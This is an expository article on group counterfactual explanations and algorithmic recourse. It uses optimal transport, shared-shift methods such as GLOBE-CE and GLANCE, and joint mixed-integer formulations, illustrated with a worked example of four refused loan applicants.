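# Group counterfactual explanations with a single transport map

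## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and optimal transport

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, close to the original, that a model would classify differently. It shows a person who has received an unwelcome automated decision how their data would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Most work on these explanations, which are part of explainable AI, treats one person at a time. A smaller, more recent literature explains a whole group at once, and some of it uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost.

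The usual example of a counterfactual explanation involves a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagined a bank telling a refused applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant learns this without being told how the model works internally. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better one next time.

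They also held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has since read the law differently. Its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The full judgment, hosted on the legal database BAILII, finds "a genuine right to an explanation" in the regulation. Providing a formula does not satisfy that right, but it might be enough to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The judges left that question to the national court and did not make this form of explanation compulsory.

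Recourse is the change a person should make to obtain the decision they want, which is called the target class. Explanation and recourse often coincide, but not always. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the smallest change that would bring a student to the average predicted grade. For the black students in their examples, the search changed the race to white. This shows that the prediction depends on race, which a student could use to contest the decision, but it is useless as recourse because students cannot change their race.

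### The nearest-point problem

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and search over inputs. Let x be the person's data, x′ a candidate counterfactual, f the model's score, y′ the wanted score and d a measure of distance. The problem is

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The left-hand term penalises a candidate for missing the wanted score, and the right-hand term for straying from the original. In practice, one solves for x′ repeatedly, raising the weight λ each time, until the score is close enough to y′. Because this search can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

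The answer depends heavily on d, which determines how a change in one feature compares with a change in another. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of that feature, because this tends to leave most features unchanged. They also tried squared Euclidean distance on the law school data. One student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With unscaled features, the student's counterfactual had a grade average of 5.3, which is above any normal scale, and an exam score of 28.9. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual had a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race.

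Later authors often replace the penalty with a hard constraint. *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) defines the counterfactual as the lowest-cost feasible x′ that the model places in the target class. If cost grows with distance, each person's counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, the line or surface where the model's prediction changes, because going further would only add cost.

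These explanations are all local, giving one counterfactual for one person. Global explanations try to cover everyone, and some methods do this by dividing the feature space into subgroups and writing a rule of advice for each. Group explanations fall between the two. *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* (Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) defines a group counterfactual as a set of counterfactuals found together for the members of a group chosen by the user. *DISCOVER* (2026) describes a further variant, distributional counterfactual explanation, which looks for a changed input distribution that moves the model's output distribution towards a target.

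### Four refused applicants

A small example makes the difference between these approaches concrete. A lender looks at two features, x1 and x2, say income and savings, on scales where one unit of either takes the same effort to gain. The lender accepts an applicant when x1 + x2 ≥ 4. Four people have applied and the lender has refused them all. Solving the nearest-point problem separately for each, with squared Euclidean distance as the cost, gives the independent solution:

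| Applicant | Data (x1, x2) | Nearest accepted point | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Q | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | 2 |
| R | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 |
| S | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 8 |

The mean squared cost is 3.5, the lowest possible for any set of accepted points. The boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 4, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, so each applicant divides the shortfall equally between the two features. P has a total of 2, which is 2 short, and adds 1 to each feature. S is 4 short and adds 2 to each.

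The nearest-point rule sends P and S to the same point because they started on the same perpendicular to the boundary, one behind the other. Q and R stay as far from P as they were, because they differ from P along the boundary. The rule also distributes the burden unevenly, and S bears four times as much as each of the other points.

### Four complaints

Valero-Leal and colleagues raise four objections to finding a group's counterfactuals point by point, and propose learning one function that moves every member of the group instead. The objections are also aimed at the leading group method, by Carrizosa and colleagues, because it too computes a separate counterfactual for each member, with only mild restrictions linking them. The objections need to be tested, and some are stronger than others.

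The first problem is crowding. Valero-Leal and colleagues describe a housing market in which a model classes a group of similar buyers as ineligible for the tier they want, such as luxury homes. The buyers look for a change that moves them consistently into a tier they qualify for, such as affordable homes. If a point-by-point method sends every buyer to the same nearest affordable house, there are not enough houses. Ehyaei and colleagues make a similar point about people accumulating near the boundary. They call this an externality because each person's move makes everyone else's harder.

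The collision of P and S shows that the mechanism is real, but whether it does any harm depends on the destination. A house has one buyer, whereas a bank with enough capital can lend to two people with identical files. Everyone will have the same nearest point only if the group is fairly compact or the list of available houses is short, and in the example Q and R went elsewhere. Valero-Leal and colleagues concede that their framework is less useful where congestion and uniform advice do not matter.

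Valero-Leal and colleagues illustrate their complaint about inconsistent treatment with group litigation, such as the mass claims over the "Dieselgate" emissions scandal, in which many plaintiffs face one eligibility rule for relief and may want the same criteria applied to all of them. They argue that point-by-point optimisation would tailor compensation to the noise in each plaintiff's data, and that the resulting patchwork would be hard to defend before a jury. They support neither this example nor the housing one with data on actual plaintiffs or buyers.

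The force of this complaint depends mostly on the shape of the model's decision boundary. It has little force for the four applicants, who all receive advice of the same form, "add half your shortfall to each feature". A small error in someone's data changes that advice only slightly. The complaint is similarly weak for any straight boundary, but a boundary with a corner can give two nearly identical people unrelated advice. Suppose the lender accepted anyone whose income or savings alone reached 4. An applicant at (1.1, 1) would be told to raise their income by 2.9, and an applicant at (1, 1.1) would be told to raise their savings by 2.9. A tiny measurement error could therefore switch an applicant from one recommendation to the other.

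Valero-Leal and colleagues object that existing algorithms have to repeat the optimisation when a new buyer or plaintiff turns up, which takes a lot of computation. This objection is fair to methods that choose the counterfactuals jointly, where a new member can even change the counterfactuals of existing members. It is less fair to the independent solution, where a fifth applicant at (1, 0) is 3 short and goes to (2.5, 1.5), and no optimisation has to be repeated.

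Such shortcuts also exist for boundaries that are not straight. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) treats tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees and in effect cut the feature space into boxes, each with one label. The method indexes the boxes once, then projects each later query onto the nearest box of the target class. The resulting counterfactual is provably the closest, and the lookup is fast enough for interactive use. Individual counterfactuals can therefore extend to newcomers, at least for models whose geometry can be indexed in advance, but the lookup does not address crowding.

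The last complaint, that there are too many parameters, applies only to joint optimisation, where some condition ties the members of the group to one another. A group of n people with d features requires n × d numbers, which is 8 for the four applicants and 2,000 for 200 people with ten features. Valero-Leal and colleagues warn that the problem may become intractable when the model is not linear and convex optimisation no longer applies. The number of parameters in a single function for the group does not grow with n. But if each person's counterfactual is found independently, the problem splits into n small searches with d unknowns each, as Valero-Leal and colleagues note for linear classifiers.

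### Moving a distribution

Optimal transport treats the group as a single distribution and measures the cost of moving it. The subject goes back to Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 studied how to move soil for fortifications as cheaply as possible.

If each of the four applicants has weight ¼, the group is a distribution with total weight 1. A function T that moves points also moves their weights, and the resulting distribution is called the push-forward of the original by T. Formally, the push-forward gives any region B the total weight of the points that T sends into B. In these terms, crowding is too much weight in one place. The independent solution pushes the four applicants forward to a distribution with weight ½ at (2, 2) and ¼ each at (1, 3) and (3, 1).

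Monge's problem fixes both the starting distribution and the target, and asks for the cheapest transport map, a function that sends each point of the one distribution to one point of the other. Suppose the lender has exactly four openings, one for each applicant, at (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). The squared costs are:

| | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
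| Q (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| R (2, 0) | 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| S (0, 0) | 8 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

The best assignment sends S to (2, 2) and P to (3, 3), for a total cost of 8 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 20 and a mean of 5. Leaving P, Q and R at their nearest points and sending S to the remaining opening would give a higher total, 2 + 2 + 2 + 18 = 24. With these openings, keeping P and S apart raises the mean cost from 3.5 to 5, because P's cost rises from 2 to 8.

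This result comes from squaring the distances, which makes one very long move count for more than two moderate ones. With plain distance the two assignments would tie, since P and S together travel equally far either way. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) illustrates the same effect with points on a line. Suppose points at 1 and 2 must move to 2 and 3. The total plain distance is 2 whether each point moves one step or the point at 2 stays and the other moves from 1 to 3, but the total squared distance is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. On a line, the optimal matching for squared distance always pairs points by rank, with the lowest going to the lowest, the next to the next, and so on. This is why P and S keep their order along the diagonal.

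In the plane there is no such ranking, and trying every assignment soon becomes impractical. There are 24 possible assignments for four people and more than 10^100 for 70 (Peyré and Cuturi, *Computational Optimal Transport*, 2018). The Hungarian algorithm, which Peyré describes in full, finds the best assignment without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of n.

### Plans, distances and Brenier's theorem

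Sometimes no transport map exists. If P were the only applicant and the target put half its weight at (1, 3) and half at (3, 1), no function could send P to both points, because a function sends each point to one place. *Optimal transport* (2020) describes this case, with one starting point and several target points, as a basic defect of Monge's formulation. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich removed the defect by letting the weight at a point divide. A transport plan π is a joint distribution that records how much weight π(i, j) goes from starting point i to destination j. The amounts leaving i must add up to the weight at i, and the amounts arriving at j must add up to the target's weight at j. The optimal plan minimises the sum of π(i, j) × cost(i, j), which is a linear program that standard software handles well. For P alone, the plan sends half the weight to each point, at a mean cost of 4.

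Splitting a point makes recourse a lottery, since two people with the same data may receive different advice. Ehyaei and colleagues accept this and draw a person's counterfactual at random from the plan. When there are as many people as openings, all with equal weight, *Computational Optimal Transport* proves that some optimal plan splits nobody, so allowing weight to divide would not lower the total transport cost for the four applicants. Ties can still occur. If two people stand on opposite corners of a square and two openings lie on the other corners, both assignments are optimal. *Brenier Isotonic Regression* (2026) states the general rule that the optimal plans are exactly the mixtures of the optimal assignments.

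The lowest mean squared distance over all plans also measures how far apart two distributions are. Its square root is the 2-Wasserstein distance, W2. W2 is √5 (about 2.24) between the applicants and the four openings, and √3.5 (about 1.87) between the applicants and the places where the independent solution puts them.

Textbook optimal transport starts with a given target distribution, but recourse has no given target, and any distribution on the accepted side of the boundary will do. The one nearest to the group in W2 is again the independent solution, with P and S on the same spot. Optimal transport by itself therefore does not relieve crowding. It needs either a target that spreads people out, which Ehyaei and colleagues propose, or a limit on how much the map can compress the group, which Valero-Leal and colleagues use.

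In 1991 Yann Brenier published a proof that if the cost is squared distance and the starting distribution is spread out smoothly enough to have a density, there is exactly one optimal map to a given target, and it is the gradient of a convex function. A convex function never curves downwards, and its gradient at a point is the vector of its slopes there. In one dimension, this means that the map never reverses the order of two points. In higher dimensions, it rules out, for example, any map that rotates the group on the way. Valero-Leal and colleagues appeal to this theorem when they look for a map rather than a plan. Four isolated applicants have no density, so the theorem can guide the search for their map but doesn't guarantee that exactly one optimal map exists.

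The independent solution does have the form that Brenier described. On the refused side of the boundary it is the gradient of

φ(x) = ¼ (x1 − x2)² + 2 (x1 + x2)

which gives (2, 2) for both P and S, (1, 3) for Q and (3, 1) for R. This function curves as the difference between income and savings changes, but it is perfectly straight along the diagonal, where both rise together. P and S differ only along that diagonal, so φ has the same slopes at both points and the map cannot tell them apart. To separate them, a map needs a convex function with some curvature in that direction as well.

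## One shared shift for the whole group

The simplest function that moves a whole group, g(x) = x + δ, adds the same vector δ to everyone's data, so it needs only one number per feature. The resulting advice fits in a sentence, such as "raise your income by this much and your savings by that much".

For the four applicants, δ has to be large enough for S, who is 4 short. The smallest vector that gets S to the boundary is (2, 2), so everyone moves by (2, 2).

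| Applicant | Start | After the shift | Squared cost | Squared cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 8 | 2 |
| Q | (0, 2) | (2, 4) | 8 | 2 |
| R | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| S | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 8 | 8 |

The mean cost rises from 3.5 to 8. The cost for S is unchanged, but the costs for P, Q and R are four times what they would be alone, and all three end up well past the boundary. There is no distortion, because the distances between the applicants do not change, and P and S no longer land on the same point. Assigning the applicants to four separate openings also kept P and S apart, at a mean cost of only 5.

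A shared shift also applies to new applicants without recomputing it. An applicant at (1, 0) moves to (3, 2), which the lender accepts. But someone with no income and a debt of 1, at (0, −1), would reach only (2, 1), and the lender would still refuse them. With a straight boundary, the shift works only for people who start no further from the boundary than S did.

*A Two-Stage Algorithm for Cost-Efficient Multi-instance Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Gregoriades, 2024) gives the general result behind the 8. If the classifier is linear and everyone's individual change points in the same direction, the smallest shared change is as large as the largest individual one. With a straight boundary and Euclidean distance, everyone's change points the same way, so the person farthest from the boundary determines the size of the shared change.

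The lender could instead accept that S's decision will not change. The vector (1, 1) is enough to change the decisions for P, Q and R, at a cost of only 2 each, but validity falls to 75%. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, describe this as a trade-off between coverage, the percentage of people whose decision changes, and average cost.

### One direction, different distances

GLOBE-CE eases the trade-off by fixing only the direction of the change. Each person i gets their own multiple tᵢ of the shared vector:

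xᵢ′ = xᵢ + tᵢ δ

The algorithm draws many random vectors of equal cost and keeps the one that would move the most people into the target class. For each person, it then tries about 1,000 multiples of that vector and records the smallest one that moves them into the target class.

If the shared direction is (1, 1), applicants P, Q and R need a multiple of 1 and S needs a multiple of 2. This gives every applicant the same change as the independent solution, so the mean cost is again 3.5. Sharing a direction does not raise the cost here because the applicants' lowest-cost changes all point the same way and differ only in length. P and S also both end up at (2, 2) again. The constant shift had separated them only by moving P further than necessary.

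A single direction works less well when people need to change different things. Suppose the lender required an income of at least 2 and savings of at least 2. It would still refuse all four applicants, but Q would need only more income, R only more savings, and P and S more of both. The table gives the lowest possible mean squared cost under each rule, depending on what the applicants must share. In every row except the first, each person can move a different distance.

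| What the applicants share | Income and savings total at least 4 | Income and savings each at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One shift | 8 | 8 |
| One direction | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Two directions, one per subgroup | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Three directions, one per subgroup | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Nothing (independent solution) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Under the new rule the best single direction is still (1, 1), which makes Q save 2 more than necessary and R earn 2 more than necessary. Varying the distance helps when some people need to move further than others, but not when they need to move in different directions. The independent solution moves the applicants the least, but it now sends all four to the same point, (2, 2).

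*GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example with two people to show that the best shared change may not be the best change for either of them. This is also true of Q and R under the new rule. Q's smallest change is (2, 0) and R's is (0, 2), and neither works for the other person. The smallest change that works for both is (2, 2). A method that computes individual counterfactuals and then picks the one that works for the most people cannot find this shared change. Artelt and Gregoriades tested such a method, by Warren and colleagues, and its shared change worked for 37% of cases in a staff turnover dataset and 6% in a law school admissions dataset.

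Kavouras and colleagues also object that GLOBE-CE's output is less simple than it looks, because each distance is in effect a separate recommendation and there may be as many recommendations as people. Ley and colleagues had already argued that people can read a range of distances fairly easily, but not a range of directions. Which view is right depends on what the explanation is for. A single direction compactly describes how the model treats the group, but a lender that wants to offer everyone the same savings plan needs a fixed amount.

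The shift can also change categories such as housing status. Models usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, and Ley and colleagues add a multiple of the shift to that row and take the largest entry as the new category. Suppose the shift is 1 for "owner", 0.5 for "lodger" and 0 for "renter". A renter becomes an owner once the multiple exceeds 1, and a lodger becomes an owner once it exceeds 2. Ley and colleagues prove that any such shift amounts to a list of if-then rules in which all the rules for a feature lead to the same category, and that increasing the multiple only adds rules to the list. On a German credit dataset, three rules about account status were enough to reverse the decision for 81.2% of refused applicants, and two more, about telephone and employment, raised this to 93.9%.

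### Finding the subgroups

A method that allows several shifts or directions must also decide which people share each one. Artelt and Gregoriades first compute everyone's individual counterfactual, then cluster the changes by direction and search for one fixed change per cluster. Clustering people by their data would be less reliable, because people with similar data may need quite different changes. Under the lender's original rule, all four applicants would fall into one cluster, at a cost of 8 each. An optional further split by cost would separate S from the rest and bring the mean cost back to 3.5. Valero-Leal and colleagues leave this method out of their experiments because they regard it as an addition to individual counterfactual algorithms rather than a fully new proposal.

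The GLANCE method starts with many small clusters of people and generates a few varied changes for the centre of each. It then merges clusters that contain similar people or need similar changes, until it reaches the number the user asked for. From each final cluster, it keeps the change that works for the most members. The distance is fixed, so with two changes, (1, 1) and (2, 2), it could serve the four applicants at the independent cost of 3.5.

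Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, form the groups and find the changes in a single optimisation. They start from a list of base shift vectors d₁, d₂ and so on. Each person i has an assignment c(i) to one of these vectors and a positive magnitude tᵢ:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + tᵢ d_c(i)

The method chooses vectors, assignments and magnitudes together, by minimising

distance + λ · validity + λp · plausibility + λs · indecision + λk · spread + λd · similarity

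The distance term adds up how far everyone moves. The validity term is zero once the model gives the target class a higher probability than any other class by at least a small margin. Furman and colleagues chose it over the usual classification loss, which keeps pushing people further into the target class after the decision has changed. The plausibility term penalises counterfactuals whose combination of features is rare in the target class, as estimated by a separate model.

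The other three terms shape the groups. Gradient methods cannot optimise a yes-or-no assignment directly, so each person starts with shares in several vectors. The indecision term pushes each person towards a single vector, and the spread term pushes the whole population towards fewer vectors. Both use entropy, a measure of how evenly something is divided. The similarity term is 1 minus the determinant of a matrix that compares the vectors' directions. It is near 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and near 1 when two of them coincide, but when there are more vectors than features, it is near 1 whatever the vectors are. Since the method starts with one vector per person, this term can have little effect on a large group.

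Other kinds of explanation are special cases of the same formula:

| Explanation | Base vectors | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One per person | All equal to 1 |
| Global, constant shift | One for everyone | All equal to 1 |
| Global, as in GLOBE-CE | One for everyone | Free |
| Group-wise | More than one, but fewer than the number of people | Free |

Furman and colleagues set the weights λs and λk to zero for local explanations and constant shifts, because there are no groups to discover. In the group-wise case, a larger λk gives fewer groups. Validity has the largest weight, 100,000, followed by plausibility and each of the two entropy terms at 10,000, and similarity at 10. In a case study on home equity credit applications, they allowed only five financial features to change and added constraints, for example that the share of revolving credit in use could only fall. The method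 found six groups. Some mainly had to reduce this share, while others mainly had to build up a record of satisfactory accounts.

### Shifts between two known populations

Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, use similar maps for a different purpose. They start with two known populations, such as a company's customers before and after an advertising campaign, and look for a readable account of how one differs from the other. An unrestricted optimal transport map may be too complicated to read, so they choose a set of simple maps and minimise

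mean cost of moving + λ · W2² between the moved population and the target

A simple map may not be able to match the target exactly, so the aim is now to get close to it. The simplest option is again a constant shift, equal to the difference between the two averages. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. To find one, Kulinski and Inouye pick the k features whose averages differ most and leave the others alone. A k-cluster map divides the population into k clusters and gives each its own constant shift. To find the clusters, they compute the optimal transport between the two populations, then cluster the pairs of starting points and destinations. Clustering each population separately could produce mismatched groups, for instance if one had a large and a small cluster and the other had two of equal size.

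The number k also serves as a ranking of interpretability. Among maps of the same type, Kulinski and Inouye treat a smaller k as at least as interpretable as a larger one. This is a partial ordering, which leaves open whether three changed features are easier to understand than three clusters. They did not check the ranking with human readers, because they considered how readable a map is to depend too much on its context. To help users choose k, they report how much of the difference a map accounts for:

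PercentExplained = 1 − W2²(moved population, target) / W2²(original population, target)

Their census example shows how a constant shift can hide differences within a group. In US data from 1994, the average shift from men to women lowered the chance of earning more than $50,000 by 20%. With four clusters, the largest gap was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, for whom the chance fell from nearly 100% to 38%.

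A map with a high PercentExplained can still be unsuitable for recourse, because PercentExplained measures average fit and recourse has to work for each member of the group. The four applicants and the four openings from the earlier example have averages of (0.75, 0.75) and (2.25, 2.25), so the constant shift between them is (1.5, 1.5). This shift reduces W2² from 5 to 0.5, which explains 90% of the difference. But S ends up at (1.5, 1.5), with a total of 3, and the lender still refuses.

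### Global and group-wise methods in the CEL benchmark

In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (July 2026) compare several of these methods under the same conditions. They present a software library and benchmark with 18 datasets, 13 for classification and 5 for regression. They ran the global and group-wise methods on logistic regression and a small neural network, with five-fold cross-validation, and averaged the results over the two models. They measured Euclidean distance, combined with a count of changed categories where the data had both numerical and categorical features.

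The global methods were GLOBE-CE, GLANCE restricted to a single group, and AReS, an older method that writes rules such as "if the person is male and earns less than $50,000, raise the salary above $50,000". GLOBE-CE and GLANCE had perfect or nearly perfect validity, while AReS had only moderate success. When AReS succeeded, its counterfactuals were closer to the original data, and GLANCE's were further away. This does not mean that AReS requires smaller changes for the same people, because, as Kavouras and colleagues point out, small changes are easier to achieve for a small subgroup, especially one already near the boundary.

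The group-wise comparison showed a similar pattern. GLANCE with several groups had consistently higher validity than T-CREx, which uses trees to divide people into groups and assign each group a change. T-CREx produced closer and more realistic counterfactuals when it worked, but its success rates were very low.

Furman and colleagues use the term "validity collapse" for cases where a single rule is applied to a whole population and fails for most of it. Their example is AReS on the Adult census data, where only about one counterfactual in six reached the target class (a validity of 0.17). They argue that dividing the population into groups helps because each rule then covers less varied people. GLANCE with several groups matched the validity of methods that treat each person separately, but its shared shifts moved people at the edges of a group towards less typical combinations of features.

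The four applicants show how a collapse can happen. The shift (1, 1) fails for S, and it would fail for most people if most were as far from the boundary as S. But a global method can avoid a collapse, since the longer shift (2, 2) works for everyone. One-group GLANCE similarly has high validity and long distances. Furman and colleagues offer a different explanation, that GLOBE-CE and GLANCE let the distance vary while AReS looks for one fixed change. This is right for GLOBE-CE, but Kavouras and colleagues define GLANCE's changes as fixed, and Ley and colleagues describe AReS as a set of several rules. Ley and colleagues attribute part of AReS's weakness to how it sorts continuous features into bins and builds its rules only from common combinations of them.

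The benchmark does not include the group-wise method from *Unifying Perspectives*, although the two papers share several authors. The evidence for that method comes from its own paper, where Furman and colleagues reported a validity of 1.00 on all six datasets. Its counterfactuals were further away than T-CREx's on every dataset, but T-CREx's figures are hard to interpret. On one dataset, T-CREx had an average distance of 0.01 with perfect validity, while the distance was 0.23 for the individual method of Wachter and colleagues, which doesn't have to compromise between people.

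## Choosing each person's counterfactual jointly

Shared shifts and directions keep a group's advice simple by restricting how each person can change. *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations* (Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales, 2024) describes a less restrictive method, which can give each person a separate counterfactual. It chooses them all in one optimisation, so it can also impose conditions on the group as a whole. The method is intended for a stakeholder, such as a bank examining its own model, rather than a single applicant.

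They compare the task to location analysis, the branch of operations research that studies where to put facilities such as warehouses. The people are the customers, the counterfactuals are the facilities, and the cost is the distance from customer to facility. The user first has to decide how many facilities to open and which customers may share one.

### Who gets which counterfactual

Carrizosa and colleagues describe four allocation rules. The first word in each name refers to counterfactuals and the last to people.

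| Allocation rule | What it produces | Example with the four applicants |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one | A separate counterfactual for each person | Everyone goes to their nearest accepted point, at a mean cost of 3.5 |
| Many-for-one | Several alternatives for one person | P can choose between (2, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 1) |
| One-for-all | One counterfactual for the whole group | Everyone goes to (2, 2), at a mean cost of 4.5 |
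| One-for-many | A few counterfactuals, each shared by part of the group | With two counterfactuals, Q goes to (1, 3) and the others to about (2.33, 1.67), at a mean cost of 3.83 |

The one-for-all rule moves everyone to the same point, whereas a shared shift applies the same change to each person. The one-for-all rule therefore produces the most crowding possible, and would be useless to a group of buyers competing for one house. Carrizosa and colleagues intend the shared point as a benchmark, a single accepted profile to compare the group with.

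For the one-for-many rule, the method alternates between two steps. It assigns each person to the nearest counterfactual, then moves each counterfactual to the accepted point with the lowest total cost for the people assigned to it. In the Boston housing dataset, a logistic regression model classed 295 areas as having below-median house prices, and the method summarised the changes for these areas with three counterfactuals.

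### When the joint problem splits

The one-for-one problem is to choose x′₁, …, x′ₙ so as to

minimise Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖², subject to f(x′ᵢ) ≥ ν for every person i

where f is the model's score and ν is the score needed for acceptance. The unknowns are the n × d numbers counted earlier, 8 for the four applicants.

Each term of the sum involves only one person, and so does each condition. Changing P's counterfactual affects neither the cost nor the validity of anyone else's, so minimising the terms one at a time also minimises the sum. With a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, each small problem even has a formula for its solution:

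x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ((ν − f(xᵢ)) / ‖w‖²) w

For the lender, w is (1, 1), which gives the earlier advice to add half the shortfall to each feature. This formula comes from the linear score, but the problem splits into one problem per person even for a random forest, as long as the total cost is the sum of each person's cost and no constraint links people.

Joint optimisation is therefore worthwhile only if something links the people. Carrizosa and colleagues suggest several linking constraints. One spreads the counterfactuals across the categories of a feature, so that the advice does not put everyone in the highest income bracket. This would directly reduce crowding, but they do not test it. Another limits the Wasserstein distance between the original group and its counterfactuals. If that distance is W2, the limit cannot separate P and S, because the independent solution is already the closest accepted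 distribution.

### Fewer features, and people left out

In *Generating Collective Counterfactual Explanations in Score-Based Classification via Mathematical Optimization* (2023), the same three authors concentrate on a link through the cost. They minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖² + λind · (number of changes, counted person by person) + λglob · (number of features that change for anyone)

The λind term favours changing few features for each person, but one person may have to change income and another savings. The λglob term favours changing few features across the whole group. If the four applicants could change only their income, the total squared cost would rise from 14 to 28, so the λglob term would drop savings from the advice only if λglob were above 14. R and S would then both be sent to (4, 0), so the λglob term can move crowding from one place to another.

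The method counts changes by adding a yes-or-no variable for each feature of each person, and another for each feature of the group. For logistic regression and tree ensembles, this gives a mixed-integer problem that standard software can solve to proven optimality, at least for moderately sized datasets.

One of the datasets covers 29,623 credit customers in Taiwan, with 14 features, and the models predict who will default. Carrizosa and colleagues took ten people whom both a logistic regression model and a random forest classed as likely to default. With a penalty only on each person's own changes (λind = 0.02), the ten counterfactuals together changed four features under either model. With a group-wide penalty instead (λglob = 0.2), they changed two features for logistic regression and one for the random forest.

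For logistic regression, the two features were the total number of months overdue and the most recent payment, and both had to go down. A borrower cannot undo past months overdue, and paying less is odd advice for someone trying to look creditworthy. The result is more useful to a bank that wants to know what its model relies on than to a borrower. Carrizosa and colleagues also computed counterfactuals for everyone the logistic regression model classed as likely to default, with limits ranging from 1 to 14 on the number of features that could change. The solutions never changed more than five features.

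The method can also leave some people out. The user decides how many members of the group to explain, and the optimisation chooses which ones. Carrizosa and colleagues prove that, when there are no links, the best choice is to find everyone's individual counterfactual and drop the people with the highest costs. To explain three of the four applicants, the method would drop S, and the mean cost for the other three would be 2.

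Carrizosa and colleagues call the people left out outliers and suggest treating them individually. On the credit data, they left out 5% of the group, or 144 people, once with λglob at 0.1 and once with it at 10, and 113 were the same both times. On the Boston data all 14 outliers were the same, but on a student performance dataset only 2 of 13 were. Whether someone counts as an outlier can therefore depend heavily on how much the user wants a short list of features. The rule also tends to exclude people like S, who would have to change the most to be accepted.

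### Keeping similar people's counterfactuals close

Another linking constraint addresses inconsistent advice. Carrizosa and colleagues require similar people to have similar counterfactuals, using a Lipschitz condition:

‖x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ‖ ≤ K ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for every pair i, j

The distance between any two people may grow at most K-fold. This gives one condition per pair, or 6 for the four applicants and 19,900 for a group of 200.

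The condition helps with the earlier example of a lender that accepts anyone whose income or savings alone reaches 4. The applicants at (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) are 0.14 apart, but their nearest accepted points, (4, 1) and (1, 4), are 4.24 apart, 30 times as far. Setting K to 10 rules out this pair of counterfactuals. The best remaining option is to give both applicants the same advice, such as raising their income to 4. The total squared distance they must move rises only from 16.82 to 17.41.

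The effect was smaller in Carrizosa and colleagues' own test. They applied the condition with K = 10 to two entries in the Boston data, using a random forest, and the distance between the counterfactuals fell from 0.51 to 0.46.

Valero-Leal and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz condition is convex, which means that any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Let u and v be two complete lists of counterfactuals that satisfy the condition, and blend them into z = a u + (1 − a) v, with a between 0 and 1. For any pair of people,

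zᵢ − zⱼ = a (uᵢ − uⱼ) + (1 − a)(vᵢ − vⱼ)

By the triangle inequality, the length of the left-hand side is at most a K‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + (1 − a) K‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, which equals K‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, so the blend also satisfies the condition. With a linear classifier and squared distance as the cost, the whole problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

But the condition does not prevent collapse. P and S start √2 apart and both move to (2, 2), so the distance between them becomes 0, which is within the limit for any K. The independent solution for all four applicants satisfies the condition with K = 1, because no two of them end up further apart than they started.

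This holds for any linear classifier if everyone is free to change every feature. The accepted region is then convex, and moving two people to their nearest points in a convex region never increases the distance between them, so the Lipschitz condition has no effect when K is at least 1. The condition does change the advice of the lender that accepts either high income or high savings, but that lender's accepted region is not convex, so the whole problem is not convex either.

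### Forbidding collapse

To prevent collapse, Valero-Leal and colleagues add a lower bound, which makes the condition bi-Lipschitz:

(1/k) ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ ‖x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ‖ ≤ K ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Distances may now shrink at most k-fold. They also put this constraint on the single function that they prefer to separate points.

Suppose K and k are both 2. P and S must then end up at least 0.71 apart. The mean cost is lowest when they move in opposite directions along the boundary, P to (2.25, 1.75) and S to (1.75, 2.25), while Q and R stay at their nearest points. It rises only from 3.5 to 3.56, compared with 8 for a shared shift.

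The mirror image of this solution, with P at (1.75, 2.25) and S at (2.25, 1.75), has the same cost and also satisfies every condition. Halfway between the two solutions, P and S are both at (2, 2), which violates the lower bound. The problem is therefore not convex, because averaging two allowed solutions can break a constraint.

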